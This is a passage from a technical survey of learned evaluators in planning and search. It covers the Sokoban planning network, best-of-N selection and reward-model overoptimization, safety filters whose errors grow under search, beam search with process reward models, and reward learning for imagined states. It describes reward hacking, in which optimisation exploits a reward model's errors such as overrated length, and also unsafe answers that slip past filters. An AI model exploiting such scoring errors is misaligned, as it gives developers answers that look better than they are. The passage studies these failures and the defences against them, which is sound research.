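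The evidence that the network compares plans is good but narrower. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it held several plans at once or had a means of choosing between them. They concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search by generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. The 2025 analysis found rival paths active together and the inhibition that selects one of them. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier work looked for a value attached to each whole plan, whereas the competition is between directions at each square. No one has found a part of the network that represents the total values of different routes side by side.

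The agent does not always compare routes thoroughly. Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through a level, which opened a shorter route for a box. The agent's plan switched to the shorter route in some levels but kept the old one in others. The researchers conjecture that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching.

The most important claim for this report, that the network uses its value estimate to choose a plan, has not been established. In the 2024 work, a probe reading the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance in the value model's output. Probes reading one square at a time explained 41% to 79%, and the researchers saw no pattern in them that matched the values of different plans. They think the value model mostly counts the squares that the agent still has to cross. If so, the network computes its value estimate from a plan it has already chosen.

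Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless argued in 2025 that the path activations themselves resemble a Q function. Positive numbers spread from targets and negative ones from obstacles, and the stronger number determines the move, much as value iteration passes high values back from state to state. They therefore describe the network as having a learned value function and call it a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

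The same paper contains the best evidence against reading these numbers as predicted reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, yet the activations don't reflect path length. In one experiment, the researchers loaded the network's memory with two routes for a box, one 13 squares long and one 7, each missing its last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which loses about 0.6 more reward in pushes alone. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the network chose the short one. It seems to choose whichever path connects first, or the one with the stronger activation if they tie. The experiment used a single level and an artificial memory state, but the result fits the mechanism. In ordinary play, all paths grow from nothing at about the same speed, so the shortest usually connects first and the network appears to prefer short routes.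 That preference is a proxy that agreed with the reward throughout training, as running right did in CoinRun.

Some part of the network does assess consequences, though. In an example from Bush and colleagues, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the player could never have reached the side it needed to push from next. Within a few ticks the plan changed to a longer route that worked. Pruning at walls doesn't obviously explain the change, because the problem was the player's access to the box. But the evidence for this kind of evaluation is a set of chosen examples in hand-made levels, with no success rate.

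So the network has a learned evaluator in a modest sense, because it computes numbers for the current board that determine which imagined path the agent follows. These numbers resemble a distance to the goal more than a reward model's output. They roughly indicate whether a path reaches a target and how soon.

### Built-in and learned evaluators

In the corridor example, changing the learned scores after training could not affect the policy-gradient agent, provided that its network had not learned to score options internally. The Sokoban network did learn to do this, so editing its path activations changes its route, even though its training algorithm belongs to the same family as the corridor agent's. As in the corridor example, true rewards that training never sampled did not affect the path channels.

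On unfamiliar boards, the agent therefore acts on extrapolated scores that no one designed, as tests on larger levels show. The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output layer so that it could run on bigger ones. It solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. On simple zig-zag levels, it solved boards up to 15 × 15 but failed on every larger one, even with more computation time. The later analysis found that activations fade as a path lengthens, because training had only required weights strong enough for short distances. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 allowed the agent to solve zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on one 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed at random.

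A long path on a big board therefore gets a weak score even if it is a good one. This error is fairly harmless because the agent just fails to finish, whereas the corridor planner walks into a penalty because its guess is too high. But the mechanism doesn't guarantee that errors will always be scores that are too low, and a wrongly positive number can lead to a plan like the path through the wall.

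Developers can compare a built-in evaluator's scores with true rewards, retrain it or replace it, because it has a name in the code, a known training target and an output in known units. An evaluator that the network developed on its own during training has none of these features, so developers can't test or change it in the same way. Its path activations aren't predictions of reward, so developers can't directly check whether they are too high.

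Someone reading the training algorithm would not find the evaluator and might be misled, because the only component labelled "value" is the value model, which plays no part in choosing moves. Guez and colleagues also trained a plainer recurrent network by the same method and found no gain from extra thinking steps, so knowing the algorithm is not enough to tell whether a network trained with it plans. Behavioural tests narrow the possibilities, but researchers had to probe and edit the network's activations to show what it was computing.

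The network's small size (1.29 million parameters) and a memory with the same layout as the board made those methods easier to apply. Even so, 21 of its 96 channels have no clear meaning, and Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how the network switches between boxes or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the chosen plan. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a network of another design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

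## Language models that pick the best-scored of many answers

The Sokoban agent's evaluator formed inside its network during training, and researchers had to probe and edit the activations to find it. Developers of language models often add an explicit evaluator. A language model is a policy that gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability, so repeated sampling usually produces different answers. In best-of-N, the simplest decision-time search, a program samples N answers to one prompt, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. The program needs no world model because each candidate is already a finished answer.

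The reward model typically learns from comparisons in which people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training adjusts the model to give the preferred answer a higher score. The model later scores new answers that nobody has compared.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose all N answers to a prompt are equally good, with true reward q. The reward model gives answer i the score q + εᵢ, where the errors εᵢ are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Each score is right on average, but the program returns the answer with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error. When N is above 1, the largest error is positive on average, so the returned answer's score is on average higher than its true reward.

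The maximum lies below x only if all N errors do, which has probability Φ(x/s)^N, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Averaging over this distribution gives an expected overestimate of about 1.54s for N = 10, 2.51s for N = 100 and 3.24s for N = 1,000. There is no simple exact formula, but a short argument gives a ceiling. For any t > 0,

exp(t · E[max ε]) ≤ E[exp(t · max ε)] ≤ Σ E[exp(t εᵢ)] = N · exp(t²s²/2)

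The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of N positive terms with their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max ε] ≤ (ln N)/t + ts²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/s, so

E[max ε] ≤ s√(2 ln N)

The overestimate is therefore proportional to the noise and grows slowly with N. Going from 100 answers to 1,000 adds only 0.73s.

Selection does no harm in this example, since every answer is equally good. Real answers differ, and the program then selects partly for quality and partly for error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the split when quality and error are both normal and independent. Of the amount by which the winning score exceeds the average score, the share that is real is

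Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If both variances are 1 and N = 100, the winner scores about 3.5 above average. Half of that is true improvement and half is overestimation. Both halves are larger with N = 1,000. Under these assumptions, more sampling never makes the returned answer worse on average, but it increases the amount by which the winning score overestimates the answer's quality.

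### When more sampling makes the answer worse

When scoring errors are normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that the top-scored answer is usually a good one with a moderately inflated score. Extreme errors are much more common when the distribution is heavy-tailed, so in a large enough pool, the answer with the largest error gets the top score, almost regardless of its quality. With heavy-tailed errors, increasing the number of answers therefore first improves the quality of the returned answer, then lowers it back towards that of a random sample.

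It can fall below that if the errors favour bad answers. Gao et al. give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, although past some point extra text adds nothing. The planner in the corridor made the same mistake with its straight line. Most sampled answers have ordinary lengths and get sensible scores, but the occasional very long answer gets the highest score.

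Suppose one sampled answer in 1,000 is bad but outscores everything else, and the reward model makes no other mistakes. Best-of-N returns a bad answer whenever the N samples include such an answer, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

| Answers sampled (N) | Expected overestimate, normal errors | Chance of returning the overrated kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.54s | 1.0% |
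| 100 | 2.51s | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 63% |
| 10,000 | 3.85s | over 99.9% |

A developer who checked this reward model on 500 random answers would have a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can choose poorly even when the reward model's average error is low. If ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the language model's own samples, they construct a case in which best-of-N falls short of a better policy by at least about 0.17 · √N · ε. The √N can be seen in a simplified case where all the error is on one answer that has probability 3/N. The error on that answer is then ε√(N/3), and a pool of N samples contains it more than 95% of the time. With N = 300, the error on that answer is ten times the root-mean-square error. This is a worst case, and a real reward model may spread its errors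 more evenly.

### Consulted at every answer, or trained in and removed

Developers can also use the reward model to train the policy by reinforcement learning, with an algorithm such as PPO, and remove it once training ends. Any errors in its scores then affect the policy's behavior only through the weights learned in training.

The reward model's errors include extrapolated scores. As the policy changes during training, it produces answers unlike the ones people compared, and the reward model has to score them anyway. A policy that has learned to write very long answers keeps writing them after the reward model is no longer used.

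As in the corridor example, correcting the scores changes only an agent that still consults them. If developers fix a reward model that overrates length, the best-of-N system changes with its next answer, but the trained policy stays the same until they retrain it.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured both uses of a reward model, best-of-N and PPO, on models of the GPT-3 family. Human judgements cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true ("gold") reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with these scores, keeping a tenth for validation. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-N or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

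They measured how far each method had moved the distribution of answers from the original one by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-N it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 at N = 1,000. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gain in gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

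where α and β are fitted constants, different for each method. The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-N the peak comes at d = α/2β. The researchers chose that formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then checked it on new data up to N = 60,000, which makes it more than a curve drawn through known points.

Larger proxies generally led to gold rewards that were higher and declined more slowly. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same.

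Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original policy than best-of-N for the same gain, so KL divergence, which measures that distance, is a poor way to compare the methods. Plots of gold reward against proxy score looked similar for the two, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and peaked at a higher gold reward. Removing the reward model before deployment therefore did not protect against its errors, because the policy had already learned them.

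Normally distributed errors cannot make the gold reward decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. This is plausible, but they did not isolate the cause, and heavy-tailed errors would also make the gold reward fall. Their setup also leaves out any difference between what human labellers choose and what people want, because the gold model is correct by definition.

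Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold reward at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this could depend on the training settings. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels should help more. If developers do this k times during training, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k, assuming the constants stay the same from round to round. The researchers did not test this prediction.

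Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model, as in direct alignment methods, which train a policy directly on comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward.

### How many answers are worth sampling

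If true reward peaks at some N, developers can try to stop there. They cannot find the peak from the reward model's own scores, because the highest score never falls as more answers are added. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive conditions under which optimising an imperfect proxy must eventually lower the true reward. They also present HedgeTune, a procedure that looks for the best search setting, and report that hedging in this way clearly beats standard best-of-N with little extra computation.

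The right N should also depend on how much data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse a simple model in which the true rewards of answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. No method can then gain more than

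σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

over the original policy. The data term follows from the argument that gave the ceiling on overestimation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data give no reason to prefer any other answer, so the gain cannot exceed the expected best of those 2pM.

For best-of-N, K is roughly ln N − 1, so the useful N grows about in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The gain grows very slowly. Once data is the limiting factor, doubling the maximum gain requires raising the number of relevant answers to roughly its fourth power.

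To test the predicted shape, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy barely distinguish the two curves, but tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root. They trained no policies and instead simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers.

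The evidence supports the shape of the curve better than it supports the explanation. In the mathematical model, comparing some answers gives no information about the others, but in the experiment all the test prompts were new, so the whole gain came from generalising to answers outside the training data.

### Safety filters and cautious selection

Many systems use two learned models to choose an answer. A safety filter rejects some candidates, and best-of-N picks the one that the second model scores highest among the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that this ranking can amplify the filter's mistakes. If 1% of samples are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the system returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

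One test used 714 adversarial prompts, with 256 answers to each from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and a separate classifier labeled which ones were unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sampled answer per prompt to 13.4% with 256. With the Skywork reward model and the same answers and filter, the share fell to 6.8%.

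The difference came from how the two reward models ranked the answers. Pools with no safe answer left accounted for 1.6 percentage points under either model, but an unsafe answer beat an available safe one in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. More search can therefore make a system safer or less safe, depending on how the evaluator ranks the few bad answers that reach it. These rates are approximate because the classifier that labels answers as unsafe is a learned model.

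A more cautious rule would keep the large pool but weaken the preference for the top score. Best-of-N can make a rare answer up to N times as likely as it was under the language model alone. Wachi and colleagues instead give each answer y that passes the filter the probability

p(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

Here p(y) is the language model's probability for the answer after filtering, and r(y) is the reward model's score, clipped to a fixed range. β controls the degree of caution, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the range has width W, no answer becomes more than 1 + W/β times as likely as before, however many answers the program samples. With W = 4 and β = 1, the limit is five times.

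Researchers call a selection rule pessimistic if it allows for the possibility that a high score is wrong. One such rule uses the lowest of the scores that several models give an answer. Huang and colleagues proposed pessimistic alternatives to best-of-N. According to Wachi and colleagues, these alternatives can guarantee, under suitable conditions, that extra samples don't make the results worse.

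In a simulation where a rare class of unsafe answers had scores five times as noisy as those of safe answers, best-of-N's rate of unsafe choices rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. The pessimistic rule's rate rose far less, and it also stayed closer to the starting rate in the language-model test with Beaver. With Skywork, however, the pessimistic rule returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, against 6.8% for best-of-N, because Skywork ranked safe answers well enough that reducing its influence made the results worse. Pessimism therefore protects against a bad evaluator but makes less use of a good one, and the developer may not know which one the system has. It also cannot remove unsafe answers that the filter has already let through.

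### Is it a mistake to learn a reward first?

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) question the whole procedure of fitting a reward model and then searching with it. They consider rewards that are either good or bad. In one of their examples, every prompt has a numbered list of possible answers, which are good up to a cut-off and bad after it. The cut-off varies unpredictably between prompts. On a new prompt, the language model produces the last good answer and the first bad one equally often.

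Data from other prompts can't be used to infer the new cut-off, so a reward function that labels answers good or bad will mislabel about half of the samples. The problem is still easy because the learner only needs to know which of the two answers is better, and the lower-numbered one is always good.

A pessimistic learner that looks at the pool before scoring also solves this example, since it accepts only the lowest-numbered answer. But the researchers give another example in which the data don't determine which of two answers is the bad one. The pessimistic learner then scores both as bad and has no basis for choosing between them.

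Their alternative trains a model to compare two answers, uses it to compare every candidate with every other, and gives the user the one with the most wins. They prove that learning is possible in their setting exactly when the alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of answer pairs for which the possible reward functions allow every combination of winners. Larger pools require more comparisons, and one wrong comparison can spoil the result, so this method also needs a more accurate evaluator as the pool grows, and the amount of data in their guarantee grows roughly with the square of the pool size.

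The negative result covers only learned rewards with two values. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a reward model with a continuous score would succeed. Reward models for language models usually have continuous scores and learn from comparisons. In the numbered example, a score that falls as the number rises would pick correctly every time. The paper therefore gives a reason to train evaluators on comparisons, which developers already do, but it does not show that best-of-N with an ordinary reward model must fail.

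### Beam search: scoring unfinished answers

When solutions are long, a program can start selecting among them before they are complete. Beam search of width k keeps k partial solutions. At each step, the language model writes k continuations of each one, an evaluator scores all k² continuations, and the program keeps the best k.

Scoring an unfinished solution is harder than scoring a finished one, because a promising start may not lead to a correct answer. The ideal evaluator is a value model that predicts the final result, but developers often use a process reward model, which learns to judge whether each step is correct. Scoring errors can do more harm than in best-of-N, since the program permanently discards low-scoring partial solutions and builds the rest of the answer on the ones it keeps.

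Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, apply the selection-error argument to a single step of this search. Among n candidates, one is right and n − 1 are wrong. The right one is better by Δ, and every score carries independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. The best-scoring wrong candidate benefits from selection by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). The right candidate gets no such bonus, because there is only one of it. Setting the bonus equal to Δ gives a critical pool size and, as n = k², a critical width:

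n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²) and k̂ = √n̂, rounded down

When Δ = σ, the critical width is 1, which means no search. It rises to 2 when Δ = 2σ and to 9 when Δ = 3σ, so a modestly better evaluator justifies a much wider search.

These assumptions do not support the paper's claim that search beyond the critical width is expected to degrade performance. The right candidate has the highest average score, so at every width the top-scoring candidate is more likely to be right than one picked at random from the same pool. The analysis also assumes only one right candidate at every width, whereas a larger pool would normally contain more. The researchers call k̂ conservative and accept that wider search may keep helping. Search would do worse than a single sample only if the errors favoured wrong candidates in a way that normal noise, equal across candidates, does not.

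The experiments used 5,975 questions in ten subjects, three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and widths from 1 to 4. They compared two evaluators. One was perplexity, which gave text a better score when the language model that wrote it had assigned it a higher probability. The other was a process reward model trained on mathematics.

| Language model | Accuracy with perplexity, width 1 → 4 | Accuracy with process reward model, width 1 → 4 |
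|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

All three models improved with the process reward model, and the gains are about twice their standard errors if the results at the two widths are treated as independent. The evidence that using perplexity lowers scores is weaker, with drops of about 1.5 standard errors for Llama and 1.2 for Mistral. The evidence that it doesn't help is clearer, since no model gained more than 0.1 points from it at any width.

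Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ, so their results are consistent with their formula but don't test it. With the process reward model, accuracy was highest at width 4, the widest they tried, so it is unknown at what width accuracy would start to fall. At width 4, running one subject with one random seed took about a week on a single GPU.

Developers can check their logs for narrow margins between the top two candidates. With Mistral on high-school biology, the margin was less than 0.1 in 44.3% of 2,770 choices made by perplexity, and in one problem a correct path lost by 0.009. When margins are this small, the evaluator is close to choosing at random. The researchers suggest comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions with known answers before trying anything wider. They also suggest subtracting the estimated selection bonus from the winning score, but have not tried it.

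### How accurate the scores must be

In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) work out when small errors in scoring partial solutions accumulate over a long solution until search with sequential Monte Carlo becomes useless. Like beam search, this method carries a set of partial solutions forward, but it randomly selects which to keep, favouring those with better scores, instead of always keeping the top k.

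The ideal score of a partial solution is the average final reward over all the ways the language model might finish it. This score equals the average ideal score of the partial solution's next-step continuations. The Bellman error ε measures how far a learned evaluator departs from this equality. At every partial solution, the two sides may differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε.

Zhu and Lu prove that any method which can only sample continuations and look up scores needs, in the worst case, work that grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3), where T is the number of steps in the solution and ε is the error in the scores. With T = 60, this expression is about 11 million for ε = 0.5 but only about 2 for ε = 1/60. An error of order 1/T is small enough to avoid this exponential growth, and they prove that sequential Monte Carlo then needs work that grows only as a power of T.

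With 20 steps, a Bellman error of 0.05, and scores that change by at most a factor of 2 per step, the guarantee requires about 1.7 million partial solutions at once to bring the output within 10% of the target distribution. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the guarantee gives a sufficient number, not the smallest one.

The accuracy condition is also demanding because it covers every possible partial solution, including those unlike anything in the training data, where learned evaluators are weakest. The analysis takes the scores of finished solutions as given. If a final score is wrong, an evaluator that is perfectly consistent from step to step can still lead the search to a bad answer.

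### What the language model never proposes

Best-of-N can return only an answer that the language model has produced. If each sample is good with probability γ, a pool of N samples contains at least one good answer with probability 1 − (1 − γ)^N. Hanneke and colleagues use the resulting rule that (1/γ) · ln(1/δ) samples are enough to keep the chance of no good answer below δ. With γ = 5% and δ = 1%, the rule gives 93 samples. If one sample in a million is good, it gives about 4.6 million with the same δ, and a perfect reward model would not reduce that number.

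The same limit also reduces the damage a bad evaluator can do. The reward model may give an enormous score to some string of nonsense. If the language model writes that string once in a trillion samples, a pool of 1,000 has a one-in-a-billion chance of including it. The corridor planner lacked this protection because it compared all 243 sequences of moves, including ones that no trained habit would have produced.

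Other ways of using the same scores can move further from the original policy. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-N as searching close to that policy, whereas each update in reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous update produced. An answer that was once too rare to sample can become common this way. A search that repeatedly revises its candidates to raise their scores might have the same effect within a single prompt. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such adaptive methods amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does, but their results do not cover these methods.

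## Shooter: scoring states that exist only in the planner's imagination

When a program picks among a language model's answers, every candidate is a finished text that a person could read and judge. A planner with a learned world model instead scores predictions, and some of them show situations that can't occur. Talvitie (2018) studied this problem in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, using a small video game called Shooter.

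A ship at the bottom of the screen moves left and right and fires bullets upwards at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point. Hitting a target in the bullseye earns 20 points, and hitting it elsewhere earns 10. The target then explodes, and the explosion looks different for each reward.

The agent plans with a world model that predicts the next screen one pixel at a time, using only a small patch of the current screen centred on that pixel, for example 7 pixels by 5. When a bullet arrives under a target, some pixels of the coming explosion are too far from the bullet for their patches to include it. The model gets these pixels wrong, so the imagined screen contains a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game.

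### Why the true reward function gives no guidance

The planner has to score this screen, but neither real play nor the rules of the game determine what the score should be. Real play pairs rewards only with real screens. Someone who knows the rules would write a function that checks each target for one of the two proper explosions, returns 20, 10 or 0, and subtracts 1 for a shot. This function is right on every screen the game can reach, and it returns 0 for the malformed explosion because that matches neither pattern. Changing that 0 to 20, or to minus a million, would leave the function equally right about the game.

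In the corridor, the reward beyond the door was −20 whether or not the agent had been there, and the agent could have learned this with one visit. An agent can't learn the reward for a malformed explosion by visiting that state, because it exists only in the planner's predictions.

For planning, the best score is 20, because the shot that leads to this screen in the world model hits a bullseye in the real game. But a world model with a different flaw might produce the same screen after a miss, and then the best score would be 0. The reward model therefore has to fit the world model as well as the game.

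### Hallucinated reward error

Talvitie turns this idea into a measure. Start the real game and the world model from the same screen and feed both the same actions a₁, a₂, …, a_T. The game passes through real states s₁, s₂, … and the world model through imagined states z₁, z₂, …, which may drift away from the real ones. The hallucinated reward error compares the game's reward at each step with the reward predicted at the same step of the imagined rollout:

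Σₜ γ^(t−1) · E |R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|

Here R is the true reward function, R̂ is the reward model, and the sum runs from t = 1 to T.

This quantity is an upper bound on the value error, the average gap between an action's true value and the planner's estimate. Suppose the planner judges an action by what happens when random play follows it. The true value is then the average discounted reward over the action sequences that random play might produce. The planner's estimate is an average over the same sequences, with R̂(zₜ, aₜ) in place of R(sₜ, aₜ). The gap between the two averages can't exceed the average of the gaps. The argument pairs each real rollout with an imagined one that uses the same actions, so the actions must not depend on the screen, and in random play they don't. Talvitie also assumes that the real game is deterministic.

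Suppose the ship fires once and the bullet hits a bullseye five steps later. With γ = 0.9, this sequence has a discounted return of −1 + 0.9⁵ × 20, or about 10.8. The rule-based function assigns the malformed explosion a reward of 0, so the planner's estimate is −1. The value error and the hallucinated reward error are both 11.8. If a reward model assigns the malformed explosion a reward of 20 instead, both errors fall to zero, although the screen is still just as wrong.

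A more familiar bound adds the reward model's error on real states to a penalty for wrong imagined states. The penalty treats every wrong state as if its score were off by the largest possible amount. Talvitie proves that the hallucinated reward error never exceeds this bound, and the error can be far smaller when the reward model gives wrong states sensible scores.

A small value error also limits how much the agent loses by following its plans. Compared with any other policy, the planner loses on average at most 4/(1 − γ) times the value error, plus a term for its shortcuts, such as running a limited number of rollouts. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 40. The value error has to be small both in the situations the planner reaches and in those the other policy would reach.

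The bound has no separate term for the accuracy of the world model, so in principle an imagined world could work even if it were quite unlike the real one, provided the rewards matched. Talvitie mentions two designs, the Predictron and Value Prediction Networks, that train a world model solely to improve reward prediction, and treats the bound as theoretical support for them. But sequences of rewards may be much harder to learn than sequences of states, especially when rewards are rare.

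### Three versions of the game

At every step of the game, the planner simulated 50 random 20-step rollouts for each available action and took the action with the highest average discounted reward. Talvitie compared three evaluators: the rule-based "perfect" function, a reward model trained on real screens, and a reward model trained on screens generated by the world model. To train the last one, Talvitie ran the game and the world model side by side and paired each reward from the game with the world model's screen at the same step. Both learned reward models added up scores for 3 × 3 pixel patterns, which is enough to represent the game's rewards exactly.

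Each round of training used 500 rollouts, after which the agent played a 30-step episode. Talvitie averaged the results over 50 trials. The table covers agents whose world model also learned to predict the next real screen from its own imagined screens, which helps a rollout recover after it has gone wrong.

| Version of the game | What the world model can't predict | Perfect reward function | Reward model trained on real screens | Reward model trained on imagined screens |
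|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game, 7 × 7 patches | Nothing, in principle | Slightly worse than planning with a perfect world model | Better than the perfect function | Best, about level with a perfect world model |
| Bullseyes move from side to side | Where the bullseyes go next | Fair | Better than the perfect function | Best |
| Original game, smaller patches | The shape of an explosion | Fails | Poor | About level with a perfect world model |

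When trained only on real screens, the world model did well in the first version. In the other two, its errors built up during the rollouts and planning failed, although in the second version, training the reward model on imagined screens still helped the agent do better than random play.

In the third version, explosions are malformed, so when an imagined bullet hits a target, the perfect function predicts no reward for the hit but still subtracts 1 for the shot. By these scores, the ship should never fire. More rollouts would not help, because they would average the same wrong scores.

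The reward model trained on real screens did better than the perfect reward function because it was less exact. The perfect function depends on screen patterns that flawed rollouts are less likely to contain, while the learned model generalised to screens outside its training data. The learned model adds up scores for small patterns, so it probably gives partial credit for a partly correct explosion. Talvitie calls this benefit coincidental, since nothing in the training data controls the scores of impossible screens. In another game, this generalisation might give a high score to a meaningless smear of pixels.

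The perfect function underestimates reward here. As in the corridor, an underestimate can last because it keeps the agent away from the evidence that would correct it. A Shooter agent that predicts no reward from firing doesn't fire. Talvitie's training procedure avoids this problem because its random rollouts include shots whatever action the planner would choose. Many of the rollouts also start from situations that an optimal player reaches. Shooter is simple enough that Talvitie had an optimal policy available, but on a harder task developers would need another source of good behaviour.

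These experiments use one small game, and Talvitie chose the patch size in the third version to produce the flaw. They show that a reward function with no errors on real states can ruin a planner, but they don't show how often this happens in larger systems. The remedy also ties the reward model to one world model, so developers who replace the world model have to retrain the reward model.

### Asking people about imagined behaviour

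Talvitie's method finds the reward for an imagined screen by taking the same actions in the real game. That is harmless in Shooter, but a robot car would have to crash to learn the reward for crashing. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) instead gets the reward from a person, using a method called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization).

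ReQueST begins with a world model trained on recordings of random behaviour. A program uses this model to compose imagined trajectories, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, with a fixed reward for each label. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and their averaged predictions give the predicted reward. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied with the reward model, and the agent acts only after that. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the more usual procedure, in which the reward model and the agent train at the same time and the agent acts in the environment while the user gives feedback.

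The most useful question to ask the user is the one whose answer would most improve the agent's later performance. Computing this is impractical, so ReQueST uses four simpler criteria:

- Uncertainty: it looks for behaviour on which the networks disagree most.
- High predicted reward: it looks for behaviour that the reward model may be overrating.
- Low predicted reward: it looks for examples of danger, which ordinary data seldom contain.
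- Novelty: it looks for behaviour far from anything the user has already labelled.

For each criterion J, the program searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the world model. A large λ keeps the questions realistic. With λ = 0 the program may ask about trajectories that could never happen.

The finished agent uses MPC and picks the plan with the highest total predicted reward. The questions about plans with high predicted reward come from almost the same search, so the user can judge the kind of plan the agent would choose before the agent carries one out.

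In the navigation test, the agent has to reach a goal region on a flat map and avoid a trap. It starts in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right, close to the trap, during the test. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with methods that use feedback only on real behaviour in the training environment. Those methods rarely reached the trap, so their reward models detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected all of them, and its agent never entered the trap.

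The reward model's first mistake in this task resembles the corridor planner's. The initial demonstrations showed neutral states in the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, inside the goal. The model extrapolated that states even further in that direction were better. The questions about states with high predicted reward were therefore about the upper right corner. The user labelled those states neutral, and the model stopped overrating that corner.

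The navigation result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers designed the task as a sanity check. The program could query users about any point on the map, even one the agent had no way to reach, and the researchers expected the method to fail without this freedom. The users were also simulated and applied the true reward rule, so nobody had to judge a strange picture. When the test and training environments were the same, ReQueST did no better than querying users about real behaviour, and sometimes did worse.

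A car-racing game gives stronger evidence, because ReQueST outperformed the other methods even though training and test used the same starting conditions. The other methods seldom left the road, so they had few examples of unsafe driving. Dropping the questions about low predicted reward hurt performance most in this game, whereas in navigation only dropping the questions about uncertainty hurt it. Realistic questions also worked best for racing, while navigation needed unrealistic ones. A developer therefore can't choose the best mix of questions in advance.

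### Real people and blurry apples

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method in a three-dimensional arena with feedback from real people. The agent has a first-person view and eats apples by walking up to them. Two apples are in the open and a third is behind a gate. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

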